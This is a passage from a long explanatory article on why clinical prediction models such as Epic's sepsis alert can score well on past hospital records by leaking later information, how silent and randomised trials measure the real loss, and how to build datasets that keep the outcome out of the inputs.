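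Tuttle and colleagues also simulated staff muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, and the average AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis silenced alerts that would have come closer to onset. A hospital that mutes alerts may therefore get much less from a model than its published AUROC implies.

### Epic's reply

Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues by citing studies in hospitals that used the same version of the model. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that patients in these studies had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in overall antibiotic use.

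This reply concerns what happens to patients after a hospital introduces the alerts, not whether the alerts come before a clinician suspects sepsis. Both findings could be true, because a doctor who has ordered a lactate test may not yet have decided on antibiotics, and an alert could still speed up that decision. However, the 44% figure matches a study that Dutta and colleagues consider open to serious bias. The study compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the alert, and it used billing codes to find those with sepsis. If the alert led staff to record more mild cases as sepsis, the death rate among coded patients would fall even if care did not improve.

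Epic had earlier answered a study of late alerts by saying that each hospital chooses its own threshold and that a lower one gives earlier warnings, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. That is correct, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms and can't change the AUROC. Epic's other main point was that it had since released a new version, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* confirms that Kamran and colleagues tested the old one.

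### Version 2 and the choice of definition

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, is trained to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of by billing codes, and can be retrained on each hospital's records. Its inputs still include medication, along with vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and nurses' assessments.

Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. They then ran it silently on 198,494 later visits between March and August 2024, so its scores could not have influenced clinicians' orders. The same scores gave different results under each definition:

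| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to time zero | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

The AUROC is higher for definitions with a later time zero, perhaps because the model then has more time and data before the deadline. But the definitions also select different patients, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. The model scored highest on a definition it had not trained on.

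Models trained on different sepsis definitions can also have the same AUROC even when the definitions label different patients as septic. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders*, only 52% of the patients with sepsis under Sepsis-3 also met the criteria for the Adult Sepsis Event. Many of the others had chronic kidney, liver or clotting disorders, which can raise the SOFA score without an infection. Yet separate models trained on the two labels both had an AUROC of 0.88. For each label, the researchers excluded more than 11,000 patients whose status was unclear, such as those with a billing code for sepsis who did not meet the definition. This probably made both tasks easier, and a live model can't exclude such patients.

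Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran and colleagues' test, keeping only predictions made before clinicians ordered cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Under the Sepsis-3 and Adult Sepsis Event definitions, neither the AUROC nor the AUPRC fell. They concluded that version 2, unlike version 1, did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis.

For Sepsis-3, this result largely follows from the definition. Time zero is the first culture or antibiotic, and the ordinary test already leaves out any prediction made after time zero. The appendicitis patient's time zero is 10:00, when her doctor orders the culture. Both the ordinary test and the test that stops at the first culture order use her highest score before 10:00, so her result is the same whatever the model does with culture orders at 10:15. In other patients the two tests may differ slightly, such as when a nurse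 draws the blood an hour after the doctor orders the culture. The Adult Sepsis Event has the same weakness, because its time zero can't be later than the first culture or antibiotic.

SEP-1 offers a fairer test because signs of inflammation and organ damage set its time zero. For the appendicitis patient, the ordinary test would run until 13:00, including three hours in which the model could use the culture order. Under SEP-1, the AUROC fell only slightly, which is modest evidence that version 2 relies less on such orders than version 1.

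Lactate orders don't set time zero in any of the three definitions. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The fall in AUROC resembles the dependence on clinicians that Kamran and colleagues found, but a model that has lost useful information would normally score lower on both measures. The AUPRC, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all thresholds, tends to rise when sepsis becomes more common among the patients tested.

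The most likely explanation is that the restriction changed which patients were in the comparison. If it removed many people who never had a lactate test, most of them would have had minor complaints, and the model can easily tell such patients apart from septic ones. Dutta and colleagues' other results show how large this effect can be. The AUROC was 0.74 among patients whom triage nurses had placed in the most urgent group, even though no predictions were removed because of an order. In that group, 18% had sepsis and the AUPRC was 0.34. The fall to 0.75 is therefore only weak evidence that version 2 relies on lactate orders.

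Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied version 2 in 227,091 visits at four health systems and set time zero when the patient first met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They then moved the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order if that came earlier.

| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | AUROC before any of the orders |
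|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 |

These small drops are the best evidence that version 2 can identify some patients before clinicians act. Version 2 also did better than version 1 on the same patients, both before they met the Sepsis-3 criteria and before clinicians placed the orders.

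The comparison with Kamran and colleagues' 0.47 is less straightforward, even though Michigan took part in both studies. The newer study includes people who went home from the emergency department, and its typical Michigan stay without sepsis lasted about 17 hours, compared with 86 hours in the earlier study. Those patients had less time to reach a high score, and many were probably easy to recognise as low-risk.

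The model was also in use at all four health systems, so its alerts may have affected the labels. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics for a patient whose organ damage has another cause. The patient then meets the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the researchers count the alert as correct and early. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They note that the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced version 2, and that version 1 had already been issuing alerts there. The stable rate makes a large new effect unlikely, but it can't be used to determine how many labels version 1's alerts had already influenced.

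The AUROCs also leave out septic patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then, because Epic advises against using the scores in that period. These patients, who got no usable warning from version 2, made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% in Michigan.

### Clinicians who would treat before time zero

An alert that comes before time zero may still come after a clinician would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

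Suppose a model predicts Sepsis-3 onset perfectly and always raises an alert four hours ahead. It would score excellently on the published measures, but a hospital that waited for the alert would start antibiotics three hours later than these clinicians recommended. Weissman and colleagues warn that using predicted Sepsis-3 onset to prompt treatment could therefore delay care.

Seven hours may overstate the gap on a real ward. All eight cases were sepsis, but ward doctors also see many patients with similar early signs who turn out not to have it. They must weigh the harm of giving those patients unnecessary antibiotics. In Kamran and colleagues' records, the median antibiotic order for a septic patient came only 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria, although a quarter came more than 11 hours before. That study defined sepsis differently, so the two figures aren't directly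 comparable.

The gap also depends on how researchers date the onset. If time zero is the first culture or antibiotic, as in Dutta and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3, treatment can't come before it. Measured this way, Version 2 gave a median warning of 3.4 hours at a threshold that caught 82% of septic patients. But when doctors are slower to suspect an infection and act, time zero comes later, so the warning appears longer even if the model raises its alert at the same time.

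## The same models on past records and on live patients

A model running on live patients can't use entries that nobody has made yet. If it scored well on past records because they included entries made later, its accuracy should fall when a hospital switches it on. Researchers have measured this fall for a few models. Some lost almost nothing and one lost all of its accuracy, but none of the studies below shows that outcome contamination was the main cause.

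### Splitting the loss into two parts

The most careful comparison comes from the Michigan silent trial, in which Ötles and colleagues predicted each day which patients would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that infects the bowel. They trained their model, a form of logistic regression, on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. They tested it on records from the hospital's research warehouse, covering July 2019 to June 2020, and then ran it live for most of the following year.

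The AUROC was 0.778 on the past records and 0.767 on live patients. Both the year and the source of the data had changed, so the difference of 0.011 could have come from either. To separate the two effects, the researchers extracted the same patients' records again after the live year ended, this time from the warehouse.

| Period | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
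| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two differ only in the source. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

- Time: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- Data pipeline: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016
- Total: −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The minus sign means that the model ranked patients slightly better in the new year. The switch from warehouse data to the live feed then lowered its AUROC by 0.016. Ötles and colleagues conclude that the pipeline was the main cause of the loss in AUROC, but the loss is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the true change could be a small gain, zero or a loss five times as large. The part attributed to the pipeline was not statistically significant either. Only 157 patients caught the infection in the first year and 188 in the second, which is too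 few to measure a difference of 0.01 reliably.

The evidence for a worse Brier score is stronger, because the interval for that change excluded zero. Almost all of the increase came with the change of year rather than the change of data source. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed which patients the hospital admitted and where it put them, so the predicted probabilities matched outcomes less well, even though patients were still ranked by risk about as accurately as before.

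### What the live feed lacked

To find out which inputs mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version in data from the first half of the live year. The AUROC before any replacement was 0.769.

| Inputs replaced with the warehouse version | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medication from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medication during the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
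| Location in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The largest gain came from drugs that patients had received before admission, which a live model may legitimately use. This information was incomplete in the live feed for two reasons. The warehouse ran up to a week behind, so the team had to fill the most recent days from other tables, and the codes that identify earlier inpatient stays can change. This looks mainly like a fault in the feed, not a leak.

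Backdated vital signs gave the warehouse data no unfair advantage here. Vital signs made up only 17 of the model's 8,070 inputs, and an hour's delay probably matters little to a model that predicts once a day. Backdating could matter more for an alert that updates every few minutes.

Other differences came from technical faults. The live feed failed on 10 of 356 days. Of the 46 patients whose live and warehouse risk scores differed by more than 0.5, 41 had many days when the feed had not run. The two pipelines also translated the same location codes differently. Some later changes to the record, such as doctors cancelling or altering drug orders, are harder to deal with. The team therefore replaced orders with records of the drugs nurses had given, which arrive later but change less.

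Later information thus appears to have added very little to this model's score on past records, partly because the model took diagnosis codes only from earlier stays. It therefore did not have the leak that Ramadan and colleagues found in many MIMIC studies. In the earlier invented example of the palliative-care code, the pipeline part alone would be 0.27, which is the drop in AUROC when the final codes are replaced with those on record on the first day.

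The method can't detect contaminated labels. All three Michigan datasets count a patient as infected if a stool test was positive, and staff ordered that test only when they suspected the infection. If missed or biased testing distorts the labels to the same degree in each dataset, subtracting one AUROC from another won't reveal it.

### A total loss caused by a file format

Performance fell much further at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict whether a blockage will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 in a silent trial from August to December 2020. In the trial, the model classed every kidney as blocked.

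The fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.50 would be expected if the model had depended entirely on leaked information. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the affected side raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When they converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. They retrained the model with the new images added, and in a second silent trial its AUROC was 0.92, or 0.91 with age and side included.

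The file format therefore accounted for about 0.34 of the 0.40 that the model lost. The remaining 0.06 could have come from the younger patients, from chance or from an overly easy first test. The original data held 1,643 kidney observations from only 294 patients, so if the researchers split them by image, the same child could have appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Losses that appear before the model goes live

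A test on later records can reveal part of the loss in advance. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained a language model at NYU Langone Health in New York to read discharge notes and predict which patients would return within 30 days. They tested it three times:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random sample from the training period | 0.841 |
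| Past records from the following months | 0.802 |
| Live, January to April 2022 | 0.787 |

Nearly three-quarters of the loss appeared between the first two tests, both of which used past records. The move to live use added only another 0.015, and even that may be because a few more months had passed. A small loss makes sense because the live model ran on each note when the doctor signed it, so its input was much the same as the text the researchers had used for training.

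The model's accuracy on live patients still overstates how much their doctors could learn from it. After the trial, six physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that the model had correctly predicted, and classed 39 as planned. The model gave these planned readmissions an average probability of 82%, compared with 32% for the unplanned ones. Discharge notes often mention a planned return, so in many of these cases the model was presumably relying on plans the doctors had already made. A silent trial doesn't expose this kind of shortcut, because the plan is in the note before the model runs.

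For the same reason, Dutta and colleagues' silent trial of Epic's sepsis model needed a separate test of predictions made before the first orders.

Hospitals sometimes have to change a model before they can run it. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that predicts death in hospital after surgery. The original had 58 inputs and an AUROC of 0.925, while the implemented version had 32 inputs and an AUROC of about 0.87. The team removed the procedure code because the model was supposed to make its prediction before the operation, and the code did not exist until afterward.

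Two changes besides the removal of the procedure code could also explain the loss of 0.05. The team dropped many other inputs because the live system had limited capacity, and they changed which patients the model covered. The original model's data included people having outpatient surgery, who rarely die and are easy to tell apart from very sick inpatients. The live version covered only adult inpatients at the larger and busier of the two hospitals. Doctors also usually know before an operation what they intend to do, so much of the information in the procedure code was probably available in another form.

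*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a more recent silent trial of a system that searches notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system processed 884 notes between May and July 2025 and did worse than it had on past records. The researchers attribute this to changes in the patients and in how staff write notes. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.79 for past side effects and 0.72 for current ones. One possible reason is that doctors have often settled the cause of a past event by the time they describe it, but are still unsure about a current one when they write the note.

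### Telling the explanations apart

Changed patients, changed practice, different live data and leakage can all lower a model's score. The Michigan method separates the first two from the last two:

| Explanation | Example | Part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed patients | UCLA's live model covered only inpatients | Time |
| Changed practice | Michigan opened new units for COVID-19 | Time |
| Missing or different live data | Toronto's images arrived in another format | Pipeline |
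| Leakage | Coders finalise diagnosis codes after discharge | Pipeline |

Researchers have to look at individual inputs to distinguish a leak from a faulty feed. If the warehouse version of an input improves the score, they need to know whether the additional information existed at prediction time. A better feed could supply information that did, such as Michigan's medication histories. If the information did not yet exist, the earlier score was too high and engineering cannot restore it. Outcome-anchored sampling is harder to classify, because it would count towards the pipeline part only if the researchers cut the re-extracted records in the same way as the original ones.

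These trials probably understate how much a badly contaminated model's performance would drop on live patients. Anyone who builds a live feed soon finds, as the UCLA team did, that it doesn't contain final billing codes, and has to remove them from the model's inputs. Most models trained on MIMIC are never connected to a live feed. The models with the worst leaks are therefore the least likely to have a live score to compare.

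Differences between the trials also make it hard to work out a typical loss. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* points out that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them differently and have no formal guidance to follow.

### Whether alerts help patients

A silent trial can't show whether a model improves care, because nobody acts on its output. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, looked for studies in which clinicians saw the output while they could still act on it. They searched five databases up to May 2026 and found nine such studies, six of them randomised trials. Care usually improved in measurable ways, such as faster antibiotics or more new diagnoses of a weak heart. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised.

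In the largest of the nine, Escobar and colleagues (2020) introduced an alert for deteriorating patients at 19 US hospitals in stages. Nurses working remotely reviewed the scores before contacting the ward. After an alert, patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the alert. Hospitals that adopted it earlier may have differed in other ways, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

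The randomised evidence on deaths comes from *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a trial of a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Among patients whose ECG the model classed as high-risk, 0.2% died of heart disease when their doctors received an alert, compared with 2.4% when their doctors did not. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 44% to 99%. The patients whose doctors received the alert also had more intensive care, which plausibly explains the difference. Contaminated inputs are easier to avoid with ECGs, because the tracing stays the same after the patient dies.

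Randomised trials of sepsis alerts mostly show faster treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one Thai hospital in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients in the United States. The alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the other group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The alert also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the pharmacist may have contributed as much to the benefit as the prediction did.

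Faster or more complete care doesn't always lower the death rate. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested pager reminders for staff who were at risk of missing a step in treating suspected sepsis. The share of patients who received complete care rose from 17.1% to 22.7%, but 8.4% of patients in the reminder group died, compared with 8.3% in the other group. With about 1,400 patients, the trial could easily have missed a difference of two percentage points in the death rate.

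Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in a non-randomised study, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. They introduced an alert called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. Over the next five months, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The mortality rate fell significantly at only one of the two sites, and the study had no department without the alert for comparison over the same months.

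Reviews of medical AI as a whole give a more favourable impression. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024), found that 81% of 86 trials reported a positive result on their main measure. Most of those trials tested imaging systems, though, and a system can find more abnormalities on an image without keeping more patients alive.

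Most devices on the market have no such trial. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Searches of a trial registry and the medical literature linked 34 of them (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Only three (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

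The count could miss trials registered in other countries or under another product name. Some devices, such as software that measures an organ on a scan, don't need a mortality trial. But the FDA's list leaves out models that hospitals build for their own use, like those in Michigan and Toronto. Even research described as real-world often relies on old records. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, covered 20 studies, 7 of which had tested their models only on past records.

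### Why an accurate model may change little

An alert helps only if staff see it, learn something from it, can do something useful in response, and do it. The NYU figures show how much the benefit can shrink. The model correctly predicted 2,692 readmissions, and 21% of its alerts were correct, so it must have flagged about 13,100 of 29,286 discharges. Physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions and judged 27 preventable. If that rate holds for the rest, about 730 alerts, or one in 18, concerned a preventable readmission. To reach those patients, staff would have to intervene in nearly half of all discharges.

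At UCLA, an anaesthetist could open a list of high-risk patients waiting for surgery. In survey responses, anaesthetists reported assessing 260 cases and taking extra steps, such as ordering another test, in 35. The hospital's death rate did not change significantly. The model may have added little to what anaesthetists already knew, since they grade every patient's general health before surgery. That grade had a lower AUROC than the model (0.81), but nearly the same AUPRC (0.103 compared with 0.111).

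Yang and colleagues raise the problem of alerts that depend on clinicians' actions. Such an alert would often reach a doctor who had already begun treatment.

A disappointing trial is therefore not enough to establish that leakage was the cause. The same result would follow if the alert was accurate but staff ignored it, if they acted but had no effective treatment, or if the trial was too small. Researchers could narrow down the cause by measuring the model's accuracy among patients whose clinicians did not see its output. If that matched its accuracy on past records, leaked inputs would be an unlikely explanation.

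A successful trial doesn't rule out leakage either. Boussina and colleagues' description of the trial by Tarabichi and colleagues suggests that the alert tested was Epic's sepsis model. Given the trial's date, it was presumably version 1. In Michigan, Kamran and colleagues found that this version's predictions were no better than guessing before the first sign of treatment. The two hospitals' patients differed, but both findings can be right, since an alert can speed up treatment even if a doctor's own order helped trigger it.

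### How an alert changes the next set of labels

Once staff act on a model's output, the hospital's records are no longer independent of the model. Take 1,000 invented patients, of whom a model flags 100 as likely to die. Without an alert, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would die. Suppose that staff respond to the alerts and save 20 of those 40:

| | No alert | Alert in use |
|---|---|---|
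| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Because the model saved lives, it appears to have become worse. A researcher who compared the second column with a test on older records might suspect a leak. Ötles and colleagues cite an article on this problem whose title includes the warning that prognostic models will be "victims of their own success".

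Retraining on the new records makes the problem worse. The labels are accurate, since the 20 patients did survive, but they now reflect the risk to patients whose doctors received an alert. A model trained on them would learn that the flagged patients' symptoms carry a 20% risk of death instead of 40%. If the hospital alerts staff only when the predicted risk is above 30%, the new model would not trigger an alert for these symptoms. Staff would stop intervening, and in a later group of the same size, the 20 patients whom an alert would have saved would die.

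When the label depends on treatment, the error can run in the opposite direction, because alerts can prompt orders that make patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition. This could have happened in the tests of Epic's version 2. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with an alert would have met the definition anyway, and that the orders prompted by the alerts add another 15. The positive predictive value then rises from 20% to 35% although the model has not improved.

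The San Diego figures are compatible with an effect of this kind. Boussina and colleagues counted patients as septic if they met Sepsis-3. They included 5,065 such patients in the 705 days before the alert and 1,152 in the 145 days after it, an increase from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. At the old rate, the second period would have had about 1,042 patients. If the other 110 were mild cases that doctors would previously not have treated as sepsis, and none of them died, the expected death rate would fall from 11.4% to 10.3% even if the alert saved no one.

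That would explain a little over half of the reported drop, but it is an extreme assumption. The second period ran from December to April, when infections are common, so there may have been more septic patients. Organ damage and lactate levels at the onset of sepsis were about the same in both periods, which is evidence against a large influx of mild cases.

The Toronto kidney model's label is whether the child eventually had surgery, so the model could influence its labels even more directly if surgeons began to use it. If a surgeon operated partly because the model predicted a blockage, the surgery would make the prediction count as correct, and the case would enter the next training set as a success.

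Researchers can't easily remove the affected patients afterwards. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that a risk score in a database doesn't prove that a clinician saw it before making a decision. Routine records may also show what staff did but not what they had decided to do. A researcher can therefore know that the hospital used an alert throughout a year but not which patients' treatment, and so which labels, the alert changed.

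## How to build and check a dataset so that the outcome stays out

Most of these faults are easier to prevent than to repair. Once researchers have extracted a table without storage times, or reviewers have read a chart to the end, they can rarely undo the mistake. A team therefore has to decide what the model is for before extracting any data. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the prediction time in advance and then establishing, for each candidate variable, whether staff knew its value by that time.

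### Fixing the prediction time and choosing the patients

Suppose a hospital wants a model to help the nurse in charge of a surgical ward decide which patients a senior doctor should see first. At 08:00 each day (the prediction time), the model will estimate each patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next 24 hours.

The team creates one row per patient each morning until the patient leaves the ward or staff record sepsis, and never chooses these times by counting back from an outcome. The appendicitis patient gets a row for Tuesday, labelled 0, and a row for Wednesday, labelled 1 because her sepsis begins later that day. By Thursday her problem list includes septic shock, so the team drops her remaining rows, as a live system could also do. Because one patient can have many rows, the team has to put all of them in either the training data or the test data.

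The choice of patients can also leak later information into the dataset. If a team builds a model for "patients with appendicitis" and finds them through discharge codes, the dataset will include patients at times before anyone had diagnosed them. Albu and colleagues recommend defining the group by what is on record at the first prediction, such as the reason for admission or codes from earlier stays. Alternatively, predictions can start later, for instance when a heart patient reaches the cardiology ward. Albu and colleagues also warn against excluding patients because of later events, such as death.

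### Rebuilding the record as it stood

The team next reconstructs what the hospital's system contained at each prediction time. With some invented times, the appendicitis patient's entries for 08:00 on Wednesday would sort as follows:

| Entry | When it happened | When staff saved it | Use as an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code | Stay two years ago | Soon after that stay | Yes |
| White-cell count | Tuesday 17:00 | Tuesday 18:10 | Yes |
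| Pulse | Wednesday 07:50 | Wednesday 08:25 | No |
| Operation note | Tuesday 15:00 | Tuesday 18:00, changed Wednesday 11:00 | Tuesday's version only |
| Blood culture | Wednesday 10:15 | Friday | No |
| Appendicitis code | Monday | After discharge | No |

If the database keeps only the latest version of the operation note, the team has to leave the note out of Wednesday's row.

Every variable also needs a known source and delay. Ramadan and colleagues want papers to include a short "variable availability statement" that gives both for each class of variable and explains how the timing fits the model's intended use. For the pulse, researchers might write that nurses chart it by hand and usually save it within an hour, and that the team filtered it by storage time. Even the old diabetes code needs checking, because a hospital may edit codes while it disputes a bill with an insurer.

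When an entry has no storage time, Albu and colleagues suggest dating it to the end of the period it belongs to. That is the end of the stay for an ICD code and the end of the day for a drug order with only a date.

Data cleaning can bring back information that the time filter removed. Suppose a model makes its prediction at 08:00, and the patient has temperature readings at 06:00 and 10:00. If the researcher estimates the 08:00 temperature by drawing a straight line between the two readings, the estimate depends on a reading taken two hours after the prediction. Albu and colleagues recommend using only earlier values to correct a series of measurements, and making only corrections that a program can repeat on live data. They advise against fixing errors by hand, since a model trained on corrected records would still receive uncorrected ones on the ward.

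If the hospital already uses an alert, the team should also extract the time each alert was shown to a clinician, because an alert can change later labels.

### Labels that suit the question

Judging whether a patient had sepsis takes different evidence from judging whether staff could have known, so a careful team collects a label for each. Reviewers can do this in two stages. They first read only what staff had saved by 08:00 and judge whether it gave reason to suspect sepsis. After the software locks that answer, it shows them the surgeon's findings and the results of specified tests from the next 24 hours, and they judge whether sepsis began in that period.

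The reviewers never see the record of death, the discharge summary or the billing codes. The list of tests and the time limit have to be the same for every patient, because a chart with a week of further results would reveal that the patient stayed ill. Some clues remain, since a culture in the chart shows that a doctor was worried. But the reviewers no longer know who died, and knowing that was the main problem in the invented example of the 200 charts.

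The model should be trained on the label for what the patient had. The label for what staff could have known is useful for evaluating the model afterwards. If the model flags patients who developed sepsis that day but whom blinded reviewers did not suspect at 08:00, it may be adding to the staff's own judgement.

An independent reference test can make the label less dependent on opinion, although none exists for sepsis. For appendicitis, a pathologist can examine the removed appendix without knowing what the model predicted. But this works only for patients who had an operation, so the team needs another method for the rest, such as contacting them a month later. Ideally, every patient gets the same test whether or not a doctor suspects the disease, and the result is not among the model's inputs.

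Changing the label can also stop a model from scoring well just by detecting a decision that doctors have already made. For models that predict death, Albu and colleagues suggest counting contact with palliative care as part of the outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 admissions, the 9 patients with the palliative-care code on the first day would already have the outcome and be excluded. The model would then have to identify 100 others, of whom 94 died without a code on the first day and 6 received the code later but survived. However, the label would no longer mean death alone, and a hospital that calls in palliative care earlier would have more positive cases.

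### What blinded labelling costs and gains

Expert review takes a lot of time and still produces errors. Albu and colleagues note that a panel can reduce the errors by reaching a consensus, but this takes even more work. They add that if a hospital wants to re-evaluate the model a year after introducing it, the same experts should label the new cases by the same procedure, which is rarely feasible.

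The evidence that blinding helps is indirect. Blinding would prevent the kind of shift that Plaum and colleagues measured in Dutch doctors who learned of a bad outcome. But those doctors were not labelling a dataset, and the experiment didn't measure how much blinded labels improve a model.

A team could use a sample of charts to measure how much knowing the outcome changes its labels. Suppose three reviewers each label 300 charts with the endings hidden, and three others each label the same charts with the endings visible. At 15 minutes per chart, this takes 450 reviewer-hours. If the reviewers who saw the endings label many more of the patients who died as septic, but not more of the survivors, knowledge of the deaths has probably contaminated their labels. If blinded review of the whole dataset would cost too much, the team can train a model on cheaper labels, such as those from a rule,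 and test it on the blinded labels.

### Easy fixes that don't work

Coders assign the present-on-admission flag in hindsight, as described earlier, so it is an unreliable shortcut for deciding which diagnoses a model may use. Its cut-off can also be too late for a model that makes predictions before the admission order. ICD10monitor's *When Inpatient Claims Are Impacted by Outpatient Services* quotes the official US definition, under which a condition counts if it is "present at the time the order for inpatient admission occurs".

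The inpatient admission order can come many hours after the patient arrives. If a patient gets an infection from a catheter in the emergency department before the order, the infection is still flagged as present on admission. A model meant to run at triage would then receive information about an infection that had not yet happened.

These rules suit their purpose. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, needs the flags to sort hospital claims into payment groups, according to its page *Coding*. The wording of the rules also changes. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) took effect in October 2026, and Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* lists clarifications to the section on these flags. Researchers therefore need the edition that applied when coders worked on the stay.

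Another common fix is to leave a gap between the last input and the outcome. This can help because it removes the hours in which staff are already reacting to the illness. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that turns the older MIMIC-III database into hourly tables for prediction models. The paper's prediction tasks include such gaps to limit label leakage, and the standard inputs leave out diagnosis codes.

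Leaving a gap before the outcome doesn't help with outcome-anchored sampling if the researcher measures the gap backwards from the outcome. In Lasko and colleagues' example, ending the septic patients' records six hours before onset would barely change the difference in length between their records and other patients', so a model could still do well by counting the days in each record.

Measuring the gap forwards from a fixed prediction time avoids that problem but can lead a team to exclude patients because of something that happened after the prediction. With a six-hour gap, the ward model would run at 08:00 and predict sepsis that begins after 14:00. The appendicitis patient's sepsis begins before then. If the team deletes her Wednesday row, the test no longer includes a patient whom the live model would have scored. The team should at least report how many such rows it removed and how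 the model scored them.

Deleting telltale words from notes has similar limits, as the spine-surgery experiment showed. A doctor's plan also affects the rest of the note, including instructions for wound care at home. A deletion can itself become a clue, as it did in the 2008 pneumonia contest.

### Checking the inputs

Albu and colleagues recommend a test that processes the same stay twice. The researcher runs the program on the appendicitis patient's complete record and keeps the row for 08:00 on Wednesday, then deletes everything saved after that time and runs the program again. The two rows should match exactly. If the highest pulse is 131 in the first row and 104 in the second, the program has used a later reading.

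This test catches programming mistakes, such as a wrong time zone or a link to the wrong table, but not wrong timestamps. If the file gives only event times, the pulse the nurse measured at 07:50 and saved at 08:25 will appear in both rows. People who know the ward may notice such errors if they read a random sample of stays in the order staff saved the entries, which is why Ramadan and colleagues recommend drawing timelines by storage time. One sign is an entry from the intensive-care system dated before the patient arrived in intensive care.

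A surprisingly strong input is another warning sign of a leak. In an example from Albu and colleagues, the most important input to a model for bacteria in the blood is a history of the same infection, which may accidentally include the current stay. But a leak can also be too weak to stand out, as length of stay was in Uddin and colleagues' model.

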